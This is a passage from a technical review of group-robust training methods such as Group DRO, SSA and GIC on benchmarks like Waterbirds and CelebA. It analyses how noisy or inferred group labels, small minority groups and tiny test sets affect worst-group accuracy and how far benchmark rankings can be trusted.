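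Han and Zou used each benchmark's validation split for comparison. The table gives the worst-group accuracy for four sources of group labels. The ERM groups come from an ordinary classifier's predictions, and the EIIL groups come from the method of Creager and colleagues. Mixup trains on blends of two examples that share either the class or the attribute, but not both.

| Dataset and training method | ERM | EIIL | GIC | True groups |
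|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, Group DRO | 75.6% | 77.2% | 80.2% | 89.9% |
| Waterbirds, Mixup | 82.1% | 85.7% | 86.3% | 89.2% |
| CelebA, Group DRO | 77.2% | 81.7% | 82.1% | 87.2% |
| CelebA, Mixup | 80.6% | 84.9% | 89.4% | 89.3% |

Using GIC's labels with Group DRO lowered performance by almost ten points on Waterbirds and five on CelebA. GIC generally had higher precision and recall for minority groups than ERM or EIIL, and it produced better final classifiers. Better labels evidently help, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of precision and recall because GIC improved both.

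Recall alone doesn't explain Group DRO's results. On CelebA, GIC's recall for the minority group was above 80%, close to the 83.6% that SSA's predictor reached with 10% of the validation split. Group DRO scored 82.1% with GIC's labels and 90.0% with SSA's. Lower precision, a different pattern of errors or less tuning could each explain the lower score with GIC's labels.

Of the CelebA photos that GIC mislabelled, 91.7% showed women labelled as men, typically women with short hair or hats that hid their hair. Han and Zou warn that such errors can fill the estimated group of blond men with blond women, and that resampling the groups then makes the imbalance worse.

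Their results only partly support the warning. Group DRO lost more from GIC's errors than the resampling methods did. Cutting every inferred group to the size of the smallest gave 83.5% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, and upweighting the inferred minority gave 84.1% and 87.2%. All four scores are higher than Group DRO's with the same labels. This may be because resampling fixes each group's weight in advance, while Group DRO lowers a group's weight when false members make the group look easier.

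Wrong labels seem to harm Mixup least, at least on CelebA. Blending photos of a long-haired blond woman and a short-haired one weakens the link between long hair and blondness, even if the second photo is wrongly labelled "man". Han and Zou suggest that such labels can be more useful than the true ones, because blending in a blond man with long hair would leave that link intact. But Mixup with GIC's labels only equalled Mixup with true labels on CelebA and was about three points worse on Waterbirds.

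The gap that Han and Zou found applies to groups inferred without training on group annotations. Their comparison also includes SSA, which scored close to or above Group DRO with true labels on the two datasets, so a few annotations seem to remove most of the gap. GIC also depends on group annotations, because Han and Zou used the validation split's group labels to decide when to stop training. Without those validation labels, Group DRO with GIC's labels fell to 77.1% on Waterbirds and 76.7% on CelebA.

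### Later work on precision and recall

*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) identifies minority examples using a classifier built to rely on the spurious attribute. It reports that this classifier's mistakes identify the worst group with higher precision and recall than those of an ordinary ERM model. Jo and colleagues still used GIC as one of their baselines in October 2026.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) argues that recall matters more than precision. Its detection method for Waterbirds flags about twice as many photos as there are true minority examples, so at least half of the flagged photos are wrongly flagged. Retraining with more weight on the flagged groups still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, while the majority groups lost one or two points. Its explanation is that giving extra weight to a majority photo does little harm if the classifier already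 gets it right.

That argument suits a method that sets the weights once. In Group DRO, easy false members also lower the group's average loss, which reduces the weight on the true members. The result comes from one dataset and a single training run, without a matched comparison with other ways of inferring groups. It shows that a half-pure group can be useful, but not how much better a purer one would be.

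## Are the labelling errors random?

Two group predictors with the same recall and precision can do different amounts of harm if they mislabel different examples. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 40% of blond men, and each predictor labels a quarter of the blond men as women. If the first predictor's errors are random, the classifier's error rate on the correctly labelled blond men is still 40%, but if the second mislabels only men whom the classifier gets wrong, that rate falls to 20%. In the second case, group DRO would give the predicted group of blond men too little weight, and the hardest men would count as members of the much larger group of blond women.

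On U-CIFAR10, where the task is to tell animals from vehicles, Sohoni and colleagues found that removing the class label from the predictor's inputs lowered the predictor's worst-group accuracy by only 1 to 5 points, but lowered the final classifier's by 8 to 11. They do not explain the difference. A likely reason is that, without the class label, the predictor could label an airplane as a bird, and the airplanes that look most like birds are also the ones the final classifier is most likely to mistake for animals.

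### How random errors would affect training

Corollary 3 in *BARACK* assumes that the errors are random within each true group, meaning that the predicted group is independent of the final classifier's loss given the true group. For example, blond men labelled as women must be no harder or easier to classify than other blond men, for every classifier that training could produce. The predictor may still make more errors in some groups than in others.

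Let $L_g$ be the average loss on true group $g$, $L_{\text{avg}}$ the average loss on the whole population, $c$ the share of false members in the predicted group, and $q_g$ the true group's share of the data. The proof gives the predicted group's loss as

$$\hat L_g = (1-a)\,L_g + a\,L_{\text{avg}}, \qquad a = \frac{c}{1-q_g}$$

For the people SSA predicts to be blond men with 5% of CelebA's validation split, $c$ is about 0.61 and $a$ about 0.615. The ERM model of Liu and colleagues misclassified 52.8% of blond men and 4.4% of people overall when each group is weighted by its share of the training set. According to the formula, the model's error rate on the predicted group would be $0.385 \times 52.8\% + 0.615 \times 4.4\% \approx 23\%$.

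If $a$ is the same for every group, Group DRO minimizes $(1-a)$ times the true worst-group loss plus $a$ times the average loss. This is Group DRO with true labels when $a = 0$ and ERM when $a = 1$, so random errors would move training towards ERM. For values in between, the worst-group loss cannot be higher than ERM's. ERM already has the lowest possible average loss, so another classifier can only lower the weighted sum by lowering the worst-group loss. The corollary also allows for sampling error of order $1/\sqrt{qn}$, as in Theorem 1.

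One step of the proof works for two groups but not, in general, for more. It gives the false members the average loss of everyone outside the group, which would be correct if they came from all the other groups in proportion to their sizes. But BARACK's predictor knows the class, so every false member of the blond men's group is a blond woman. Blond women make up only 14% of the people outside that group. Under the corollary's own assumption, the correct expression is

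$$\hat L_g = \sum_{g'} P(z = g' \mid \tilde z = g)\, L_{g'}$$

where $z$ is the true group and $\tilde z$ the predicted one. With the blond women's error rate in place of the population average, the predicted group's error rate is the 27% estimated earlier instead of 23%.

This correction also changes the result of training when the predicted labels are useless. If they contained no information about gender, both predicted blond groups would have the average loss of all blond people, and both non-blond groups would have that of all non-blond people. Group DRO would then minimize the loss of the class with the higher loss, instead of reducing to ERM. On CelebA, this is probably a better fallback than ERM, because balancing the classes alone greatly improved LaBonte and colleagues' last-layer retraining.

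The proof also uses a single value of $a$, although $a$ is usually much larger for rare groups. Suppose it is 0.6 for blond men and zero for non-blond women, and that ERM has a loss of 0.5 on the men, 0.3 on the women and 0.15 on average. The predicted losses are then 0.29 for the men and 0.30 for the women. A classifier with losses of 0.51, 0.28 and 0.155 has predicted losses of about 0.297 and 0.28, so Group DRO would select it, even though its true worst-group loss is higher than ERM's. In principle, then, random errors can make Group DRO slightly worse than ERM. On Waterbirds and CelebA, however, Group DRO with pseudo-labels beat ERM by a wide margin.

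### Replacing the predictor's errors with random ones

Sohoni and colleagues call the assumption of random errors very strong, and they tested how much it matters. For each dataset, random seed and number of annotated examples, they counted how many members of each true group BARACK's predictor assigned to each predicted group. They then changed true labels at random until the counts matched, and ran Group DRO on the resulting labels with the settings they had chosen for BARACK.

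This design keeps recall, precision and where the false members come from the same, so the two sets of labels differ only in which examples are mislabelled. If BARACK's errors fell on examples that are especially harmful to mislabel, its final classifier should do worse than the one trained on labels with random errors.

In most settings the two classifiers had similar worst-group accuracy, with BARACK's generally slightly higher. Sohoni and colleagues suggest that BARACK may have had an advantage because they did not retune for the random labels. They published this comparison as a plot without exact figures, so small differences are hard to judge.

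The exception was U-MNIST with few annotated digits, where BARACK did worse than the random version. The gap shrank with more annotations and was probably never large. With eight annotated examples per digit, BARACK scored 96.2%, only 2.4 points below Group DRO with all true labels.

The task may explain the exception. On U-MNIST, the predictor has to recognize individual digits and the final classifier has to tell whether a digit is below five, so a badly written eight is difficult for both. On Waterbirds, the predictor needs the background and the final classifier needs the bird, so a photo that is hard for one can be easy for the other. But this does not explain U-CIFAR10, where both models also have to recognize the same object, yet Sohoni and colleagues report no such gap.

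The experiment also made systematic errors less likely for BARACK's predictor, because its annotated subset had groups of equal size and so the class did not help to predict the attribute. SSA's predictor learned from a random sample of CelebA, in which almost all the blond people were women. A developer with such a sample could discard photos until the groups are equal in size, and Sohoni and colleagues found that doing so did not meaningfully reduce final accuracy. But SSA's smallest CelebA training sample had only 4 blond men, so equalizing its four groups would leave only 16 photos.

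### Errors that follow a pattern

When the annotated subset is skewed, a predictor may infer the attribute from the class, for example by using hair colour to predict gender. Han and Zou had to guard against a related problem in GIC, where a model meant to predict the spurious attribute can learn features of the class instead.

A shortcut of this kind lowers recall for the minority groups, as it seems to have done for SSA's predictor on CelebA. Corollary 3 allows recall to differ between groups. Its assumption fails only if the examples the predictor mislabels *within* a group are harder or easier than the rest of that group.

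If poor image quality caused the labelling errors, the mislabelled examples would also be harder to classify. Gender and hair colour are both difficult to recognize in a dark or blurred photo, so the predictor and the classifier are likely to fail on the same blond men. Group DRO would then underestimate that group's loss, as in the example of the two predictors.

A shared shortcut could have the opposite effect. A predictor that relies on hair colour is most likely to mislabel men whose hair is obviously blond, and the final classifier should classify these men easily. The predictor may also mislabel men with long hair. A classifier that associates blond hair with women would probably get many of them right too. In both cases, the mislabelled men are the ones who least need extra weight.

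The blond women whom the predictor labels as men could also be useful, even though they are in the wrong group. If they resemble men to the classifier too, it will fail to recognize them as blond more often than other blond women. Suppose the ERM model misclassified 40% of them instead of the 10.9% typical of blond women. The error rate in SSA's predicted group of blond men would then be about 45%, much closer to the true 52.8% than the 27% expected if the labelling errors were random.

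This advantage might disappear once Group DRO has trained the classifier to ignore gender, because long hair would then no longer help it recognize a man as blond. Most long-haired blond men would still be in the large group of blond women, where they have little influence on training.

Some methods rely on their labelling errors being benign. *Correct-N-Contrast* takes the spurious attribute from an ERM model's predictions, so the minority examples it misses are those the ERM model already classifies correctly. The paper reports that the method can improve robustness substantially without extremely accurate attribute predictions.

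Jung and colleagues' experiment on UTKFace is the clearest evidence that systematic errors can also do harm. In it, random errors left much smaller fairness gaps than a predictor's own errors did. The experiment did not use Group DRO, so the result may not carry over to that method, but it shows that the agreement in BARACK's experiment does not always hold.

A direct test would compare the final classifier's accuracy on held-out blond men whom the predictor labels correctly with its accuracy on those whom the predictor mislabels. Sohoni and colleagues compared only overall results, and Nam and colleagues reported the predictor's recall for each group without linking it to the final classifier's mistakes. The benchmarks contain the labels needed for this test.

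### When Group DRO concentrates on a noisy group

Group DRO gives more weight to a group with a high loss, whatever the cause. In *Focus on the Common Good*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) showed how this can go wrong, using generated points with two features and assigning the class by whether the features' sum was positive. There were two majority groups of 450 points each and a minority group of 100. They flipped the class labels of 20% of the training points in one majority group.

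A linear classifier could not memorize the flipped labels, so its loss on the noisy group stayed higher than on the other two. When a fifth of the labels are wrong at random, the lowest average loss a classifier can reach without memorizing them is about 0.50, while the two clean groups have no such limit. Group DRO therefore ended up training only on the noisy group.

The labels were flipped at random, so the flips did not move the ideal boundary between the classes. Group DRO did worse than Piratla and colleagues' own method, Common Gradient Descent, because it ignored the 550 clean points and learned from the 450 noisy ones. Its learned boundary varied much more between runs (variance 1.88 against 0.32), and its worst-group test loss was higher (0.35 against 0.25). In a similar experiment with handwritten digits and a deeper network, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 85.9%, compared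 with 88.8% for Common Gradient Descent.

Common Gradient Descent (CGD) favours the group whose training step most reduces the loss of all groups together. If $g_i$ is the gradient of group $i$'s loss, it gives the most weight to the group $j$ with the largest

$$\sum_i g_i \cdot g_j$$

A training step that fits flipped labels tends not to help the other groups, so a noisy group no longer gains weight just because its loss is high. With true group labels, CGD also reached 88.9% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA, each about four points higher than the researchers' own runs of Group DRO.

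Piratla and colleagues corrupted the class labels and kept the group labels correct, so only part of their result applies to group predictors. An example with a wrong group label still has the right class label, so the error does not make it impossible to classify. If the errors are random within each true group, every predicted group's loss is a weighted average of the true groups' losses, so it cannot exceed the loss of the worst true group. Random errors therefore cannot create a new high-loss group for Group DRO to upweight.

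Systematic labelling errors can make Group DRO focus on the wrong examples. If a predictor labelled every blurred photo of a blond person as a man, the predicted group of blond men would include many photos too blurred to show hair colour. The group's loss would stay high, and Group DRO would keep training on it at the expense of other groups. The strong regularization that Group DRO needs would make this worse, since it stops the network from memorizing the blurred photos.

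Piratla and colleagues left noisy group labels to future work. They mention an earlier method by Zhou and colleagues that handles them by weighting each example as well as each group.

Weighting individual examples by their loss is riskier than weighting groups if some class labels are wrong. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) found that the per-example methods concentrate on mislabelled examples. Its alternative lets a second network choose the weights but limits the information this network can use about each image. Randomly mislabelled photos share no simple feature, so the network cannot single them out. On clean data, the method scored 86.3% on Waterbirds and 80.9% on CelebA, about the same as JTT. It did much better than JTT when some class labels were wrong.

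Group DRO has some of this protection because it cannot raise the weight of a single photo. But a wrong class label also moves a photo into another group, so a few mislabelled photos can overwhelm a small group. Correcting class labels using similar examples works well when errors are evenly spread, but Jo and colleagues (2026) found it much less effective when errors are concentrated in the minority groups. Their method, POTER, fixes each example's weight before training, so a high loss cannot increase it.

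*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also learns a weight for each example, using a small set with reliable group labels. Almost all mislabelled minority examples received weights close to zero, and worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the class labels were corrupted. In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) give an efficient algorithm for a single-neuron model. Its worst-group loss stays within a constant factor of the best achievable even if some labels are arbitrarily wrong, but they assume that the groups are known.

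### Experiments with random attribute errors

In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) flipped attribute labels at random, at rates of up to 20%. They retrained the last layer of an ERM network rather than using Group DRO. For retraining, they used half of the validation split and either upweighted the smaller groups or cut the larger ones to the same size. They tuned on the other half, with clean labels.

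Their theory shows how quickly random errors undo this balancing. Suppose the classes are equally large, and each of two minority groups has a share $\pi$ of the data. If a fraction $p$ of the attribute labels is flipped, each group that appears to be a minority has the share

$$\pi_p = (1-p)\,\pi + p\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \pi\right)$$

After balancing according to these labels, each true minority group has the share

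$$\frac{(1-p)\,\pi}{4\pi_p} + \frac{p\,\pi}{4\left(\frac{1}{2} - \pi_p\right)}$$

With $\pi = 2.5\%$, the two minority groups together make up 5% of the original data. Balancing with correct labels raises their share to 50%. If 5% of the labels are flipped, their share of the balanced data is only 25%, and if 10% are flipped, it is about 16%.

Theorem 3.7 states that worst-group accuracy falls smoothly as $p$ increases and reaches ERM's level when half the labels are wrong. Corollary 3 predicts the same behaviour, and the proof of Theorem 3.7 supports it, but only for linear classifiers, equal class sizes and groups that differ only in their average features.

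The next table gives worst-group accuracy with upweighting. The last column shows results for RAD-UW, the researchers' own method, which uses no attribute labels for training.

| Attribute labels flipped | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | RAD-UW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.1% | 82.6% | 82.4% | 78.7% | 83.5% |
| MultiNLI | 74.3% | 69.2% | 66.2% | 65.9% | 68.5% |
| Waterbirds | 90.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 92.5% |
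| CivilComments | 81.1% | 81.0% | 80.9% | 80.7% | 81.6% |

Errors made no difference on Waterbirds because its validation split already has balanced backgrounds. On MultiNLI, with 10% of the labels wrong, group labels gave almost no benefit over retraining with no balancing, which scored 65.4%. The same error rate does more damage than on CelebA because MultiNLI's smallest group is rarer within its class. With 5% of the labels flipped, true members make up about 55% of CelebA's predicted group of blond men, but only about 30% of MultiNLI's smallest predicted group.

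Stromberg and colleagues conclude that methods need to ignore attribute labels to be robust to errors in them. However, RAD-UW also works with predicted minority examples. It trains a simple classifier, with a penalty strong enough to make it rely mainly on the shortcut, and upweights the examples that the classifier gets wrong. These predictions also contain errors, but they are systematic rather than random. The results on CelebA and MultiNLI therefore suggest that such errors can do less harm than a 10% rate of random ones.

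The CelebA results also allow a rough comparison of SSA's errors with random ones. Randomly flipping 10% of the attribute labels gives the predicted group of blond men 90% recall and about 36% precision, and it lowered worst-group accuracy by three to four points. With 5% of the validation split, SSA's predictor had 76% recall and an estimated 39% precision, and the final classifier scored about three points lower than with the full split. SSA's errors thus seem to have lowered accuracy about as much as random ones would, though the two experiments trained their final classifiers differently.

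Studies from 2026 have tested wrong group labels in other settings. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) compresses a training set into a few synthetic images per class and uses group labels to keep the result fair. On one dataset, corrupting up to half of the group labels widened the fairness gap from 20.2 to 37.0 points, still well below the 56.3 points with ordinary compression. The errors were artificial, as in Nadir and colleagues' tests on skin images.

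Delzer and Bender instead used the errors of a real labelling tool. They ran Group DRO and several other methods with both true group labels and labels from SpRAy, which computes heat maps of the image regions that influenced a classifier and sorts them into clusters. A person can then label a whole cluster at a time. SpRAy's labels were least reliable when the features were complex or the minority groups were very small, which is when robust training most depends on accurate labels.

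## How far the benchmark results can be trusted

Most of the evidence on group predictors comes from Waterbirds and CelebA, which both make the problem easier than it would be in practice. Every example in them has a group label, so researchers can choose a convenient subset to treat as annotated and reuse settings that others tuned with far more labels. The test sets also contain few examples of the groups that determine worst-group accuracy. In CelebA, that figure is usually measured on 180 photos of blond men.

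### An unusually balanced annotated subset

The table gives each group's share of the training, validation and test splits, based on the counts in *Mind the GAP*.

| Group | Training | Validation | Test | Test photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: landbird on land | 73.0% | 38.9% | 38.9% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds: landbird on water | 3.8% | 38.9% | 38.9% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds: waterbird on land | 1.2% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 642 |
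| Waterbirds: waterbird on water | 22.0% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 642 |
| CelebA: non-blond woman | 44.0% | 43.0% | 48.9% | 9,767 |
| CelebA: non-blond man | 41.1% | 41.7% | 37.7% | 7,535 |
| CelebA: blond woman | 14.1% | 14.5% | 12.4% | 2,480 |
| CelebA: blond man | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 180 |

The creators of Waterbirds set aside 20% of the pool of birds used for training photos to make the validation photos, as *ExMap* (2024) describes. Balancing the validation backgrounds was easy because the photos are composites. A developer with real photos would have to find examples of the rare combinations of subject and background.

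Suppose the developer can annotate 60 photos, or 5% of the Waterbirds validation split. A random 60 from that split would include about 30 minority examples (23 landbirds on water and 7 waterbirds on land). A random 60 from the training set would include about 3 (an expected 2.3 landbirds on water and 0.7 waterbirds on land), with a 49% chance of including no waterbirds on land. SSA trains its predictor on only half of the annotated subset, and 30 random photos from the training set would have a 70% chance of including no waterbirds on land.

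A random sample of training photos would need to contain about 570 photos to include 7 waterbirds on land on average. Lokhande and colleagues did annotate training photos, and only 5 of their 508 came from the smallest group. Even 570 training photos would be less useful than the 60 validation photos in one respect, because about 95% of the training photos would show a bird on its usual background, and a predictor could learn to infer the background from the bird.

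Choosing photos by class label helps a little. A sample of 30 waterbirds and 30 landbirds from the training set would include, on average, about 1.5 examples of each minority group.

SSA's 87.1% on Waterbirds with 5% of the validation split is therefore weak evidence of what 60 ordinary annotations can achieve. Its 86.7% on CelebA, which took 993 annotated photos, is a better guide to how many annotations the method needs.

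### When people withhold their group

Group labels are *missing completely at random* if every example is equally likely to be annotated, whatever its class, group or other characteristics. The annotated subset then differs from the whole dataset only by chance. Lokhande and colleagues need this assumption for their guarantee when they estimate group frequencies from the annotated examples, and they hid labels at random in their experiments. Group predictors depend on a similar assumption because they learn from annotated examples and then label the others.

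Waterbirds violates the assumption in a way that helps the predictor. In the combined training and validation splits, 70% of waterbirds on land have annotations, compared with 11% of waterbirds on water.

When people withhold their gender or ethnicity, the annotated examples may differ from the rest in a harmful way. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 blond people are men, and that half of the women but only a tenth of the men state their gender. The annotated subset then has 450 women and 10 men. Men make up 2.2% of this subset, compared with 10% of the whole population and 16.7% of the people who withheld their gender.

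Worst-off DRO would estimate the share of men at 2.2%. Unless the slack $\epsilon$ were at least 7.8 percentage points, its set of possible labellings would exclude the true one and its guarantee would not hold.

A group predictor would also go wrong, even with unlimited data. Men are a fifth as likely as women to be annotated, so the predictor learns odds of "man" that are five times too low. A face with a 0.3 probability of being male in the whole population would get 0.08. For a person who withheld their gender, the correct probability is higher than 0.3, because men withhold more often:

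$$\frac{0.3}{0.7} \times \frac{0.9}{0.5} \approx 0.77, \qquad \frac{0.77}{1 + 0.77} \approx 0.44$$

The predictor is therefore least accurate for the people whose labels it has to supply. The annotated subset would not reveal the error, because its 10 men and 450 women could also have come from a population with 2.2% men in which everyone is equally willing to answer.

The problem is easier when annotation depends only on something recorded for everyone. For example, if annotators labelled blond people twice as often as others, a developer could give each annotated blond person half the weight. Lokhande and colleagues suggest this kind of correction, which weights each example by the inverse of its estimated chance of being annotated. They leave the case under this weaker assumption to future work. The correction does not help when the chance of being annotated depends on the missing gender.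 In that case, the developer needs outside information, such as the true share of men among blond people.

### Choosing a model with eight blond men

With 5% of CelebA's validation split, Nam and colleagues had only 4 blond men left for choosing the group predictor's settings, so a single mistake changed the measured recall for this group by 25 percentage points.

The final classifier's accuracy on blond men was measured on all 8 annotated examples, so each mistake lowers the score by 12.5 points and only nine scores are possible. If the classifier classifies 85% of blond men correctly, the standard error of this estimate is 12.6 points, compared with 2.6 points when using the 182 blond men in the full validation split.

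Errors of this size can easily lead to the wrong choice. Suppose one classifier has a true accuracy of 85% on blond men and another has 75%, and their mistakes on the 8 men are independent. The worse classifier would score higher about 20% of the time and tie another 22%.

SSA nevertheless did well at this level, and its standard deviation over three runs was only 1.1 points. One reason may be that few settings were left to tune. For the final image classifiers, Nam and colleagues took the learning rate and the penalty on large weights from Liu and colleagues, whose main experiments used every group label in the validation split for tuning. The count of 993 annotated photos excludes the labels used to choose those settings. A developer with a new dataset would have to find suitable settings with the few annotations available.

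In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) try to avoid the shortage by generating a balanced validation set. They cluster the training images by their features in a pretrained network, without using annotations, and fine-tune an image generator to produce images of each cluster. After merging nearly identical clusters, they retrain the classifier's last layer on equal numbers of generated images from each cluster.

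This method reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA without using group labels for training or model selection. Its CelebA score is only a point below the one SSA achieved with 993 annotated photos. But the method relies on its clusters matching the spurious attribute, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some rare clusters may reflect pose or lighting instead.

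### What 180 test photos can distinguish

An accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ test photos has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 90% on CelebA's 180 blond men has a standard error of 2.2 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 4.4 points either way. The same accuracy on 642 Waterbirds photos has a standard error of 1.2 points and an interval of 2.3 points either way.

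The standard deviations in published tables don't include the error from having so few test photos. They show how much the score changes when researchers retrain the network with a different random seed. Every run is tested on the same 180 men, so more runs would not reduce this error.

The next table compares some of the main differences between methods with their sampling error. The last column is based on the assumptions that the two methods' mistakes are independent and that the worst group on Waterbirds is one of the two waterbird groups.

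| Comparison of worst-group accuracy | Gap in points | Gap in test photos | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: PG-DRO over SSA | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| CelebA: soft over most-likely labels, same predictor | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| CelebA: SSA over DFR | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| CelebA: SSA over JTT | 8.7 | 16 | 3.7 |
| Waterbirds: PG-DRO over SSA | 2.0 | 13 | 1.7 |
| Waterbirds: soft over most-likely labels, same predictor | 3.0 | 19 | 1.7 |
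| Waterbirds: DFR over SSA | 3.9 | 25 | 1.6 |

The true standard errors are probably smaller, because two methods tend to fail on the same photos. If two classifiers disagreed about the hair colour of only 9 of the 180 blond men, the standard error of their difference would be about 1.7 points, still too large to confirm a gap of one or two points. The averages in the papers do not show how often the methods disagree.

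SSA's lead over JTT on CelebA is more than twice its standard error, and its lead over ERM, at more than 40 points, is beyond doubt. The order of SSA, PG-DRO and DFR on CelebA could be due to chance. If two methods make mistakes independently, narrowing the 95% interval for the gap between them to two points either way would take about 1,700 test images of blond men, nearly as many as the 1,749 in CelebA's three splits combined.

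Recent papers still rank methods by smaller differences. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports 91.4% on CelebA for its own method, compared with 91.4% and 91.0% for two earlier ones. The larger gap, 0.4 points, is less than the change from classifying one more blond man correctly. On CivilComments, its method leads by 0.3 points, with a standard deviation of 1.0.

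Differences between implementations are often larger than differences between methods. For Group DRO with true labels on Waterbirds, Park and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 78.6%, taken from an earlier benchmark study. Lokhande and colleagues obtained 83%, Nam and colleagues 89.2%, and Sagawa and colleagues 91.4%. These scores span nearly 13 points, although the method and labels are nominally the same. A comparison in which one team trained both classifiers, such as Ghosal and Li's test of soft against most-likely labels, is therefore more informative than one that copies a baseline from another paper.

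Medical test sets can be even smaller. The smallest test group in Nadir and colleagues' skin cancer data has 27 images, so an accuracy of 65% on that group has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

### A test with eight minority examples

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a comparison of correction methods under much harder conditions. They cut most of their datasets to 800 training and 200 validation images and kept the shortcut in both splits. In the *symmetric* versions, 98% of each class follows the usual pairing, which leaves two minority groups with 8 training and 2 validation images each. The *asymmetric* versions have one such group. They trained the networks from random weights instead of pretrained ones.

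The study covers five tasks:

- In Squares, a synthetic dataset, the class is the brightness of a small square and the spurious attribute is the brightness of the background.
- In CelebA Smiling, the attribute is the opacity of a watermark added to each photo.
- CelebA Blond uses hair colour and gender, as in the standard benchmark.
- In Camelyon17, the task is to detect breast cancer in tissue images, and the attribute is the hospital, which is visible as a colour cast.
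- In Follicles, the task is to tell whether an ovarian follicle has started to grow, and the attribute is its size. This dataset has 1,507 images and no artificial skew.

Delzer and Bender generated group labels with SpRAy, but its automatic clusters of heat maps were almost never usable, so they plotted the heat maps in two dimensions and drew the clusters by hand. They doubt that someone who did not already know the attribute could repeat their best results.

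The precision of the two predicted minority groups was 100% and 82% for symmetric Squares, where the attribute is easy to see, 76% and 63% for Follicles, and 20% and 58% for symmetric Smiling. The group with 20% precision contained 30 images, 6 of them correct, while the true group had 10. The researchers could not get usable labels for four dataset versions: both versions of CelebA Blond and one each of Smiling and Camelyon17.

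The table gives worst-group accuracy for the five datasets that had usable labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Group DRO, true labels | Group DRO, SpRAy labels | DFR, true labels | DFR, SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 50.3% | 49.0% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 58.8% | 56.0% | 50.0% | 45.2% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 4.8% | 40.8% | 34.1% | 18.8% |
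| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 75.6% | 38.6% | 60.5% | 57.5% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 59.3% | 70.8% | 66.7% |

SpRAy's labels usually gave lower scores than the true ones, but the effect was erratic. On Camelyon17, Group DRO scored 37 points lower with SpRAy's labels, which put it below the uncorrected classifier. On Smiling, where the labels were worst, it scored 36 points higher with them. Delzer and Bender attribute such swings mainly to model selection. When a minority group has only two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

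This affected methods with many settings most. P-ClArC, for example, removes the direction that represents the attribute from one layer of the network. On asymmetric CelebA Blond, the first layer scored best on the validation images, but the sixth did best on the test images. Group DRO and DFR have few settings to tune, so there was less chance of choosing a setting that happened to get both validation images right. SSA's final phase also has few settings, but its group predictor adds more.

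Even with true labels, Group DRO barely improved the classifiers on CelebA Blond. It reached 39.4% on the symmetric version and 43.0% on the asymmetric one, one to two points above the uncorrected classifiers. On the full CelebA dataset, it gains about 40 points over ERM. The shortage of blond men is one possible reason for the difference. Another is that the networks had no pretraining, and a third is that Delzer and Bender applied Group DRO to classifiers that already classified every training image correctly, which left little loss to correct.

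The counterexample method of Bender and colleagues, which needs no group labels, did better on the asymmetric version (67.9%). But it had extra help, because a classifier trained on balanced data replaced the human expert who checks the altered images.

Delzer and Bender's study does not directly test the propagation of a few annotations, because SpRAy received no annotated examples and no group predictor was trained on any. Labelling a small part of the data by hand and predicting the rest would be an obvious alternative to try, though Delzer and Bender write that they know of no broadly applicable alternative to SpRAy except manual labelling. Propagation would save little work on this dataset, since a person could label all 1,000 images. The study is more useful as a warning about what happens to robust training and model selection when a minority group has ten members.

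### Several attributes at once

Most of these experiments involve a single spurious attribute with two values. CivilComments has eight attributes, but Nam and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, merged them into one for training.

SSA's predictor therefore never had to predict which identity a comment mentions. This simplification also prevents Group DRO from accounting for differences between identities. A classifier could do well on average across non-toxic comments that mention an identity and still label too many harmless comments about Muslims as toxic, because those comments are grouped with comments about other identities.

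Separating the identities would require many more groups. Eight binary attributes and two classes make $2 \times 2^8 = 512$ groups. The validation split has 45,180 comments, so 5% of it is about 2,260, or an average of 4.4 per group. Since few comments mention several identities, most of the groups would have no annotated examples.

A separate predictor for each identity would avoid this shortage, because each could learn from all the annotated comments. But their mistakes would accumulate across the labels of each comment. If eight predictors were each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, only about 66% of comments would have all eight labels correct.

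Some groups may also be missing from the training set, and pseudo-labels, however accurate, cannot supply examples of them. Park and colleagues tested this case with coloured digits by removing one of the four groups from training. Group DRO with true labels then had a worst-group accuracy of 44.1%, compared with 9.7% for ERM and 59.6% for their method. Their method uses the remaining groups to estimate which differences in the network's features come from the colour and which from the class, and penalizes reliance on the colour.

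Real datasets can also contain shortcuts that nobody intended to study. When Delzer and Bender applied SpRAy to CelebA Blond, it often grouped the photos by background colour instead of gender. On Camelyon17, it picked out a few images that were partly covered by a black bar and all belonged to the same class. Annotations of gender or hospital would not help with either feature.
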